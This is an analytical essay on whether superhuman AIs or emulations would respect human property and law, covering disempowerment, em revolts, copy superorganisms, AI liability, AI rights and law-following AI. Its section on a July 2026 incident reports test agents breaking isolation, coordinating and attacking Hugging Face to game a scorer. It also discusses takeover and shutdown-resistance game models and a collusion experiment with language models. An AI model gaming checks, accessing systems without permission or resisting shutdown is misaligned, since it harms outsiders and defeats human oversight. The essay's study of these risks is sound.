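Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of the future even if AIs never coordinated to seize power. In their view, states look after citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Past governments seized property and revoked rights, but they still depended on people, and those that failed to meet basic human needs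 eventually collapsed. A state run by AIs might not depend on people, so it might survive even if it neglected those needs.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why the law protects people differently than Hanson did. If they are right, the law has protected ordinary people mainly because the powerful needed them, and this reason will disappear even if AIs still need peace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, humans remain rich but control an ever smaller part of the economy. If humans and AIs each start with half of all wealth and earn the same returns, but humans spend 5% of their wealth each year while AIs spend 1%, humans own about 1.6% after a century. They may still be richer than ever if growth has been fast, and Hanson expected something like this. On the simple model, AIs would also have less to gain by robbing them.

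In *absolute disempowerment*, humans struggle to meet basic needs. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains for human necessities because AI customers are more profitable. People with savings could still meet their needs if their wealth kept pace with the prices of necessities. Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that could push an economy in this direction, but these incentives alone do not determine how far it would go.

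### The dispute over owning galaxies

The argument about human property revived at the end of 2025. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, asked what would happen to inequality once machines could do all the work. Today, when the rich accumulate more machines, workers become scarcer relative to machines and wages rise. If machines could replace workers entirely, wages would no longer rise this way, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital. The richest and most patient investors would keep pulling further ahead. Trammell and Patel concluded that only a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world, could prevent extreme inequality.

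Their critics asked why humans would still own the capital. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, listed continued human ownership among several unstated assumptions and collected others' objections. Yudkowsky compared holding legal title against superintelligent AIs to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that AIs could become so capable and still be governed by property law as people understood it in 2025. Zvi expected that AIs allowed to own property would end up with nearly all of it. If humans did not lose their wealth fast enough, he expected the AIs to coordinate to take it while still respecting each other's property.

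Unlike the sea in Yudkowsky's comparison, AIs might own property under titles in the same registry as humans and want other AIs to respect those titles. Hanson thought this was the most important point. Even so, his argument offers little reassurance to people who hope to own galaxies. If humans owned 99% of everything and AIs did all the work, the AIs could multiply their wealth a hundredfold by taking the humans' share. Hanson had said in 2008 that nobody would enforce claims on that scale.

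This makes the transition dangerous, because AIs may become strong enough to take human property while humans still own a great deal. If the AIs cancel the largest human claims and find that their own property is still secure, they may lower their estimate of *q* and become more willing to cancel the small ones.

Trammell and Patel's own proposal raises a similar difficulty. They suggest that people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so a government could perhaps equalise income from capital "without setting precedents" for violating personal rights more generally. They may be right, but if human voters can take most of a billionaire's fortune and still feel secure in their homes, AI voters might feel just as secure after taking most of humanity's wealth.

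In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit argued that the human share of capital would probably fall to roughly zero even if no one seized it, because AIs would understand new kinds of investment better than humans would. He also rejected Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people might keep political power through their capacity for destruction, for example with biological weapons, because such weapons endanger humans far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would see a large free population as a liability and want to shrink it.

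A threat of this kind can deter AIs from attacking, but it also gives them a reason to attack besides seizing human wealth. In the model, if humans are likely to destroy 1% of the AIs' wealth when left alone, the AIs gain as much by removing that threat as by seizing a 1% share. The threat need not shrink as the economy grows, even if the human share does.

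## Copies of one mind: obedience, revolt and joint action

The simple model of precedent risk treats each AI as a separate owner that fears for its own property. Copies of one mind may not fit this model. If a million copies care about each other as much as about themselves, they can act together without courts or contracts, and none of them needs much legal protection from the others. Shulman and Hanson argued about such copies in November 2008, in posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint.

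### Ems who rent their bodies

Hanson expected cheap ems to exist in huge numbers regardless of the law. A government could ban them, or allow only ems that start life rich enough never to work. But the profits from cheap ems would create a vast black market that only harsh worldwide enforcement could stop. He thought the open question was whether they would be illegal, enslaved or free. Free ems, which he preferred, might rent the hardware they run on and face eviction if they don't pay, or buy it on credit and face repossession.

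Most ems would be poor, because competition from new copies would push their wages down to about the cost of renting the hardware they run on. Ems with savings could invest like anyone else, but the rest would have almost nothing to spare.

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman argued that when everyone earns barely enough to live on, a small difference in productivity decides who survives. Suppose a computer that can run one em rents for $100 a day, and Alice, a programmer, earns $101. Training an em to use a new programming language costs $1 million, which no em could afford, but an investor can train one em, Bob, and run a million copies of him, so the training costs $1 per copy. If each Bob earns $110 a day, his backers can offer $108 for a computer, which Alice can't match even though her earnings are less than 10% below his.

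Bob doesn't get rich either. Nearly all of his $110 goes to whoever owns the computer and whoever paid for his training, and somebody will soon train a replacement for him. In Shulman's version, millions of Alices live on one of Google's server farms. They know that Google is about to evict them in favour of the Bobs, which means death for an em with nowhere else to go. Shulman asked whether the Alices would leave peacefully or use politics and violence to get capital from its owners. They would have many potential allies, because most other ems could expect the same treatment before long.

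### Shulman's dilemma

In Hanson's scenario, humans are among the property owners, living on rents and investments while ems do the work, including fighting in any em army. Shulman pointed out that the power to use violence often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal title to capital. He concluded that the owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make ems obey, by force or by shaping their motives, even when obedience meant death.

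On one side of his dilemma, humans can keep their wealth only if ems are so obedient that "whole lineages will regularly submit to genocide", even though most of the population expects to be next. On the other side, if anyone can control ems this well, a leading state could use them to create a singleton by force, ending the world of many competing powers that Hanson describes.

Shulman made a stronger claim about disobedient ems than about obedient ones. He said that disobedient ems were *likely* to expropriate the owners, but only that obedient ones would make a singleton *feasible*. To create one, a state would still need a lead over its rivals and would have to want to use it.

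It also seemed historically unrealistic to Yudkowsky that ems would let humans trade them like goods for more than a week, since they would be smarter, faster and far more numerous than humans and have all the usual human drives. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority.

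Even if Shulman is right about who the victims tend to be when a genocide happens, that doesn't answer Hanson's question of how often prosperous minorities live in safety. Shulman also argued that ems could endanger humans without a massacre, by voting for ordinary redistribution. If all income were shared equally, a human's share could be too small to live on, since a human body costs far more to keep alive than an em.

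### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on 24 November in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He thought ems would not need to be abnormally obedient. Hunters would have found farming repugnant, and farmers would have felt the same about industry, but the groups that adopted the new way of life displaced or converted the others. People with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery, genocide, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and very few of their cultures were totalitarian.

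This record is weaker evidence than it looks that the Alices would go quietly. The slaves and old people usually faced people who were stronger or better armed, whereas the Alices would be skilled workers in a society where ems did nearly everything, and the guards might expect to be evicted themselves. The record is better evidence against the other side of the dilemma, because it shows that people can submit to terrible treatment without a world government arising from it, although no past ruler could make a billion copies of his most loyal officer.

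Hanson also expected lenders to think about revolt before they lent. They might have to promise every em a decent retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality. If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a million retired Alices running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost only as much as a thousand working ems. This would remove most of the ems' reason to revolt without requiring special obedience. But Hanson added that cultures that rarely had revolts even without such promises would have a substantial competitive advantage over those that made them.

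He listed six other ways to prevent revolts without slavery. Shulman's dilemma suggests two questions about each, which the table addresses in turn.

| Hanson's suggestion | How it could prevent a revolt | Would it help a state seize control? |
|---|---|---|
| Build in hardware that can track and disable a body | Ems can't hold on to bodies they no longer pay for | Yes, since whoever holds the switches can disable opponents |
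| Bring in better versions slowly | Few ems face eviction at the same moment | Hardly |
| Keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate hardware | The Alices find it harder to organise | Hardly |
| Favour groups of copies with several kinds of training | Some Alices survive when one skill becomes worthless | Perhaps, if ems learn to accept death for the sake of their other copies |
| Train ems with no history of revolt, even in simulations | Owners avoid likely rebels | Yes, since a state could test for loyalty in the same way |
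| Have other copies of the same mind own the bodies and pull the plug | An Alice faces another Alice and not a stranger | Hardly |

Hanson did not know which of these would work best but was willing to bet that something would. Together they make revolt less likely, though he had tested none of them. The last one has a drawback for his argument, because if Alices own the bodies that other Alices rent, ems hold that capital instead of humans. Humans could still lend money to the Alices who own the bodies, but they would depend on those Alices to repay it.

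The list is less effective against a singleton, since at least two of the six methods would be useful to a state that wanted one. Shulman replied that he had already considered such methods and agreed that they could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's. His point was that Hanson's scenario implied that powerful methods of control existed. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have worked peacefully elsewhere, and that neither practice seemed remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world regime.

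That is true of repossession in a society with many lenders and governments. Shulman was worried about a single government that got the methods first. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret state project with a six-month lead would use them to set up a singleton. Hanson had earlier called this the sort of thing an economically powerful Stalin might do and proposed that everyone agree to avoid it. Shulman thought such an agreement among bloggers was no reason to put the chance below 1%. Hanson gave no figure in reply but asked for a detailed account of how the regime would arise. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

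Hanson therefore gave a reasonable answer to the danger of revolt, and neither man settled how likely the singleton was.

### Copies that would die for one another

Both men had assumed that an em would resist eviction unless someone prevented it from doing so. Shulman (2010) later asked, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, what would happen if the ems didn't mind. The paper uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The usual biological comparison is an ant colony.

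He thought such groups would be far more productive than ems who cared mainly about themselves. People do their best work when they are rested and undistracted. A firm could save a copy of its tax adviser at her sharpest moment of the week, start a fresh run of that copy for each client with a half-hour question, and delete the run afterwards. Every client would get her at her best, and nobody would pay for the time she spent resting. Shulman estimated this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, and an adviser who cared about her own survival would try to escape.

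The gains from experiments might be even larger. A superorganism could teach a thousand copies of one member, each by a different method, then keep the copy that learned best and delete the others. It could test changes to the emulation software the same way, most of which would damage the mind.

Deleting copies after a day would also keep them loyal. Experience might gradually change what a copy wanted, but a day would leave little time for that before a new copy from the same saved file replaced it. When Shulman suggested in 2008 that copies could form cartels of unprecedented size and cohesion, Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. But twins have lived separately for years, much longer than a copy that is deleted on the day it is made.

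Few people may be willing to live like this. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die. He granted that the question concerns a successor, not copies that exist beside you. A person might also accept deletion for other reasons, as a soldier accepts death for her country. In any case, one willing and talented person would be enough to supply a whole labour market. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let her copies outbid everyone else for hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

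### What superorganisms would do to a market

Hanson had argued that AIs would protect human property because they needed the same law to keep peace with each other. A superorganism needs less of that law. For example, a company that trains an excellent em would normally rely on copyright, because unlicensed copies would otherwise multiply until their wages fell to subsistence. Shulman noted that a superorganism could limit its own copying without a court's enforcement, since every copy would want the group to make a profit.

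Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion ems do all the world's work. If they are separate individuals, about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs of ems might cheat each other, and the only practical protection is a general rule about owners that covers strangers. If the same billion ems belong to 100 superorganisms of ten million members each, only 4,950 pairs need protection. A hundred parties can sign treaties that name each of them, and humans are much easier to leave out of such treaties than out of a rule that protects every owner.

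Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population in return. Selfish individuals would each face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. Members of a superorganism would regard the same losses as no worse than the routine daily deletion of copies, if they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and run new copies.

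Shulman thought this ability to act together made a singleton easier to achieve, for good or ill. Copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident, and enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Several superorganisms could also merge their power by treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and regularly resetting the inspectors to saved states would keep them from carrying military secrets home. Such a singleton might prevent an endless race in which every group has to risk its sanity or its values to keep up. Shulman therefore wanted people to choose and test the first ems very carefully.

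Hanson answered the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that in both nature and business, small groups share values much more closely than large ones. The parts of a single brain share values more than the members of a species do, and a team is more united than a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, he would have expected to see more of it in large groups.

He also doubted that shared values were enough for joint action, since two people can want exactly the same thing and still get in each other's way. A superorganism that keeps going back to one saved mind loses much of what its copies learn. If one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent lawyer, there may be no way to merge them, so the group must either keep both and let their values drift apart, or use a single mind that is mediocre at both jobs. Making ems more loyal might also make them less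 mentally agile.

How much this matters depends on numbers nobody has. If a generalist does each job 20% worse than a specialist, but copies at their sharpest moment do three times as much work, the superorganism still gets much more done. But if few jobs can be divided into one-hour pieces, Hanson is probably right.

Hanson thought that ems could get most of the same gains through property, contract and trade. An em could agree, before being copied, that the copy would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. He had said in 2008 that a possible person would prefer a short life to none, and Shulman had objected that people who don't exist yet can't take part in a deal. A more practical problem is that a copy may remember agreeing to the terms and still change its mind when the money runs out, as some borrowers do, so the lender still needs a way to enforce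 the contract. Hanson accepted that ems who kept such bargains peacefully would have some advantage, but he thought that producing them would require much less selection than producing ems devoted to a superorganism.

His most important objection for human property was that superorganisms would still need law. Even if copies of Alice never stole from each other, they would have to worry that copies of Bob might rob or enslave them. Once a system of property existed between clans, extending it to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort. This shows that superorganisms would want protection from each other, but not that they would want a general law rather than a list of treaties. Human owners are much safer under a general law.

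Hanson expected copies of the same mind, after the same intensive training, to agree on values more easily and so coordinate "a bit better". He gave such groups a large role in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an em society, which calls all the copies of one original human a *clan*. He suggested that clans would be natural units for finance, legal liability and political representation. He did not expect members to merge into one body. A clan that is liable for its members' debts can be sued, and it is more like an extended family or a guild.

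### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

Shulman's 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* applied his argument to any intelligent program that people can copy cheaply, not only to brain emulations. Some current AI systems fit part of the description. A company trains one model and runs it as thousands of separate agents, each of which starts from the same saved state, does a task and stops.

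The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a large example. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems and had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model, and most of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

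The investigators studied these 1,200 agents because they had used the message board, so they were not a random sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Among the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused or held back on ethical grounds, including one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

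The agents apparently wanted to get a good score. Many of the problems were impossible to solve in the required way. The agents thought software would check their work for cheating, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI was not running that check. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 gave reasons such as helping their peers, returning favours or making the group more powerful. An agent could have several motives at once, and the investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

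Some agents did take risks for the others by running experiments that could ruin their own chance of success but might produce information for the group. One agent with plenty of computing budget left was reluctant to end its run early until others persuaded it that it had almost no chance of success anyway. Another promised to take part in an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours and then seems to have agreed under pressure.

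This looks like the self-sacrifice that Shulman described, but the agents often thought they had little to lose. Many of the volunteers had almost used up their budgets or believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own when it decided that the danger to its score was too great. These cases also do not show how the Alices would behave, because an em would fear death as a human does, while an agent that gives up its run may lose nothing it wants except a score.

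This also lends some support to Hanson's claim that shared values don't guarantee coordination. The agents were nearly identical and wanted much the same thing, but they overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and accidentally impersonated one another. They responded by inventing rules under which an agent could be the "owner" of a shared file and others could post a hold or a veto. In one case the owner disappeared, and another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and only then replaced the missing file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent and left the file alone. After the accidental impersonations, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who was speaking.

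These rules protected the agents' projects but not Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that had gained access to a cloud computing account and reasoned that it was free to look around because the other agents had placed no hold on it. Many agents recognised that the people affected had not given permission, but went ahead anyway. So a group of AIs can respect each other's claims while ignoring those of outsiders, at least for a few days. Exclusion in the sense of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate would require more. The agents had no savings or long-term plans, so they had no reason to fear that an attack on one owner would put their own property at risk. The incident therefore did not test Hanson's argument, which relies on that fear.

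The evidence has other limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the judgement of Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse under other circumstances.

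It is also unclear why the agents worked together so readily. They were copies of one or two models, which is Shulman's explanation. But a single trick that fooled the scorer would have helped all of them. That common interest might have led even selfish agents with quite different minds to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration, and they may simply have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues saw very little explicit trade and did not notice agents trying to live off the work of others.

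The GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked alongside the other model, but both models came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how AIs with different aims, such as a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, would treat each other. To find out, researchers would need to test agents from several developers on tasks in which one agent could succeed only at another's expense.

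## Giving AIs rights and duties under human law

Hanson argued that AIs would spare humans to protect their own institutions. His argument holds only if those institutions work and cover both AIs and humans. At present they cover AIs only through their owners. If an AI empties a customer's bank account, the customer can sue the company that runs it, but nobody can sue or fine the AI.

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson proposed to begin with the owners. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who should be allowed to keep their dogs only if they can pay for the harm the dogs might do to neighbours. Developers should likewise have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm from their AIs. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he expected developers and insurers who feared a large claim to test for dangerous behaviour and to slow development if the results warranted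 it.

### Making owners pay

How well this kind of insurance works depends on the insurer's judgement. An insurer who thinks an AI is harmless will charge a low premium and ask for few tests. Hanson read Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate how dangerous a new AI was.

Hanson worked out the idea in more detail in 2023, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. He wanted a policy that would help a great deal if a runaway AI was likely and cost little if it was not. Drivers usually have to pay for an accident only if they were careless, but people who use dynamite or keep tigers have to pay however careful they were. Hanson thought this stricter rule should apply to certain harms done by AIs, because nobody knows how much care is enough. Owners would have to carry insurance and pay damages of

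*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, while *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven of the signs are that the AI was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, and stealing other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

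Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and an AI does $9 million of damage. Its owner would pay $10 million if none of the signs were present, $270 million if three were, and about $66 billion if all eight were.

Hanson would make the owner pay so much more because he expected many near misses for every disaster. For each AI that hides its plans well enough to take over, there should be others that try to hide them and get caught. An owner who faces ruin over a near miss has a strong reason to prevent it, and the same precautions should help prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky commented that if this regime were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

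Courts might find the warning signs hard to apply. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a judge would have to decide whether the agents had deliberately deceived anyone and whether OpenAI's monitoring had been negligent. With *F* at 3, each of those findings would triple the damages.

Damages beyond what a company can pay also add no deterrence. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. If a company and its insurer can pay $50 billion between them, the company loses the same amount whether its AI does $60 billion of damage or $6 trillion. The Institute for Law & AI points to a worse case, in which the harm leaves no working legal system to collect the money.

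Both publications recommend a remedy much like Hanson's, in which courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) combines this with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Suppose one in every thousand near misses turns into a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each of the other 999 would make developers bear roughly the full expected cost. But someone would have to know the one-in-a-thousand figure, and most companies could not pay such damages many times.

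Another blogger answered Hanson in June 2023 with a post also called *Foom Liability*. The blogger at first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on the most advanced AI research, but came to prefer it to a pause. The post suggested that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion would cover only a tenth of the trillion-dollar catastrophe.

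A more serious problem is that the scheme depends on near misses. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky expected no stage at which the AI would be visible but still weak enough for others to destroy. If he was right, the first failure that warranted a lawsuit might never reach a court. Liability and insurance premiums also give incentives to owners, not AIs, so they no longer restrain an AI once it escapes its owner's control.

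### A game between humans and AIs

The law could instead deal with AIs directly. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. They think these rights would make humans safer, and their argument does not depend on AIs being conscious or deserving anything.

They consider AIs that can plan, have goals of their own and might be able to defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Being switched off would stop the old AI from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. It can expect the police and perhaps the army to take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone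 bears the risk that the AI will fight back.

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include switching AIs off or retraining them to have different goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs get 1,000, humans get 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
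| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | AIs get 3,000, humans get 3,000 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off and have nothing more to lose.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would not be enough, because humans would be safe only while they kept exploiting the AIs. Humans would still make AIs work, but would treat them well enough that obedient AIs got 1,500, leaving 3,500 for humans. AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. If humans became more generous and left the AIs alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

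The arrangement is also fragile. If the winner of a one-sided attack got 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to share, because humans would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 and keep at least 3,000 for themselves, a total of 4,000. AIs could also expect humans to withdraw the right as soon as it was safe, since whatever the AIs receive comes out of the humans' share.

### Why contracts might keep the peace

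Humans and AIs cannot escape the dilemma by signing a contract not to attack each other. If the AIs broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If the customer took the vaccine and refused to provide the computing time, the AI could sue for what it was owed.

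AIs would need the other rights to make such contracts worthwhile. If an AI had no property rights, its owner could take whatever it earned. If it had no right to sue for injury, a customer could offer it terrible terms and threaten to destroy it for refusing.

In the model, each exchange gives both sides 3 units, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Peace is then the better choice, if each side expects the other to keep it. If the AIs think humans are about to attack, they should still attack, since they would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by showing AIs that humans understood the value of trade and intended to continue it.

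The figure of 1,667 exchanges leaves out the chance that trade will end early. Humans might change the law, or someone might invent a cheaper substitute for what they sell. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the AI can expect about a thousand exchanges, worth a total of 3,000, so it does better by attacking at the start. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if that chance is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein write that valuing future gains less than present ones would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That is true when the discount is small, but above 0.06% per exchange, no number of exchanges would be enough.

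The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000, however rich humans become. If humans saved what they earned, an AI that attacked after 1,667 exchanges could take those savings as well. For peace to last, the value of future trade would have to grow as fast as the value of the human property an AI could seize by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation also depends on neither side knowing when the last exchange will be. If both knew, the AIs would gain by attacking just before it, so humans would gain by attacking a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. This condition may not hold if AIs can forecast roughly when human work will become worthless to them.

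Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups in recent times. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade discourages violence, but in both cases the two sides had similar abilities, and neither could expect the other to eventually have nothing to sell.

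### When AIs outgrow the bargain

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking, as in the 99.9% case earlier. Humans might foresee this and attack while they still had the advantage.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. They worry in particular that an AI with many copies could coordinate with them, and that its contract and property rights would then no longer give it enough reason to remain peaceful. But withholding these rights from AIs does not stop companies from improving and copying them. Companies that sell the work of AIs want better AIs and more of them, so governments would have to restrain the companies too.

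The proposal also works only if humans have something AIs want. At first, humans own nearly all the computers and power stations, so AIs have plenty to buy. Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs have bought these, the argument fails unless human work is still valuable. They appeal to comparative advantage, the reason Ana could sell reports to an AI that was better than her at everything.

They add that the outcome depends on which resource the AI is short of. Their example is an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might pay people well to maintain its servers, because every chip used to guide a maintenance robot is one fewer for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it would rather seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because people use energy it needs, and it can maintain the servers with less than they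 would require.

These two cases may be hard to distinguish over a long period. An AI that is short of chips can build more chip factories, which use energy and land. Human workers might therefore be safe from such an AI for some years but not permanently.

Salib and Goldstein expect peace for a different reason than Hanson does. Their model treats all AIs as one player, so it contains no rival AIs that need protection from each other. The AIs spare humans because trading with them is profitable. Hanson argues that AIs would spare humans because the AIs fear one another, a reason that could still hold after humans had nothing left to sell. It would disappear if the AIs merged or trusted each other completely, but trade might still protect humans as long as their work was useful.

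Rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose could also help create the shared institutions that Hanson wanted. An AI that owned property would have a stake in those institutions and something to lose. A court could fine it for fraud or violence, and the fine would matter because the AI's owner could not simply take everything it had. Salib and Goldstein consider this one of the main benefits of such rights, because it would give AIs' legal duties some force.

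They doubt that AIs would need the vote. Noncitizen immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without voting, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that trade stops being worthwhile. But private rights alone could eventually make AIs richer than all humans together, and humans would then be the ones at risk of being taxed too heavily.

### Obeying the law for its own sake

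The AIs discussed so far obey the law because they benefit from doing so. Suppose an AI that keeps a bank's accounts discovers it can take $1 million from a dormant account without leaving a trace. If it obeys the law only to avoid punishment, it will take the money. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors have argued that developers should instead build *law-following AIs*, which would refuse to break the law even if their owners told them to. A law-following AI would leave the money alone. It could have legal duties without rights or property.

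The two kinds of AI differ most in the situation Yudkowsky feared. He assumed that a dominant AI would choose whichever option benefited it more, but a law-following AI would not decide that way. It would also refuse to help expropriate humans even when its own property was safe, so human owners would no longer have to rely on AIs' fear of one another for protection.

This could help even if some AIs were not law-following. If some AIs reported thefts from humans or refused to deal with the thieves, selfish AIs would have a reason to respect human property too. The Chivalry strategy in Glass's tournament protected its generous neighbours in a similar way, but only when it was common enough.

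It would be difficult to tell whether an AI was really law-following, because an AI that obeyed only to avoid punishment would behave the same way while people were watching and able to punish it. Hanson described Yudkowsky as believing that an AI's values when it was weak would be a poor guide to its values when it was strong, and its record of obedience might be no better. A developer could leave money in fake dormant accounts and see whether the AI took it, but an AI clever enough to recognise the trap would leave the money alone whether or not it was law-following.

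Training an AI to respect the law is also part of the problem that Yudkowsky wanted to solve with Friendly AI. The law may be an easier goal to specify than human happiness, since legislatures write it down and courts settle disputes about its meaning. Grace also pointed out that people can detect a broken rule more easily than bad values. These advantages make it easier to say what the AI should do, but they do not ensure that the AI will keep that goal after it redesigns itself.

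A law-following AI would also obey bad laws. If a legislature imposed a land tax that gradually forced humans to sell their property, the AI would collect the tax. If AIs could vote or influence judges, they could change the law without breaking it. Humans would then need some control over the content of the law, as well as AIs willing to follow it.

### Whether language models keep market rules

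Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents obey rules that reduce their profits. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a ban backed by penalties in a Cournot market, a model in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Two firms, each run by a language model, could both make two products, A and B. In the earlier experiment that the researchers set out to replicate, one firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for each unit on sale. If the firms compete normally in both products, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, customers pay $70 and each firm earns $1,800. The firms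 can arrive at this split without exchanging messages.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the models to maximise their firm's long-run profit. The models could see up to 30 rounds of past prices and output and could keep notes, but could not talk to each other. The experiment had three versions:

- In the ungoverned version, the models received no rule about collusion.
- In the written version, their instructions prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned them that someone might be monitoring them.
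- In the enforced version, a program watched for signs of collusion. It gave a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profits, and could finally suspend the firm from the market. Firms could earn their way back to good standing.

The researchers ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against themselves and against each other. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

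| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
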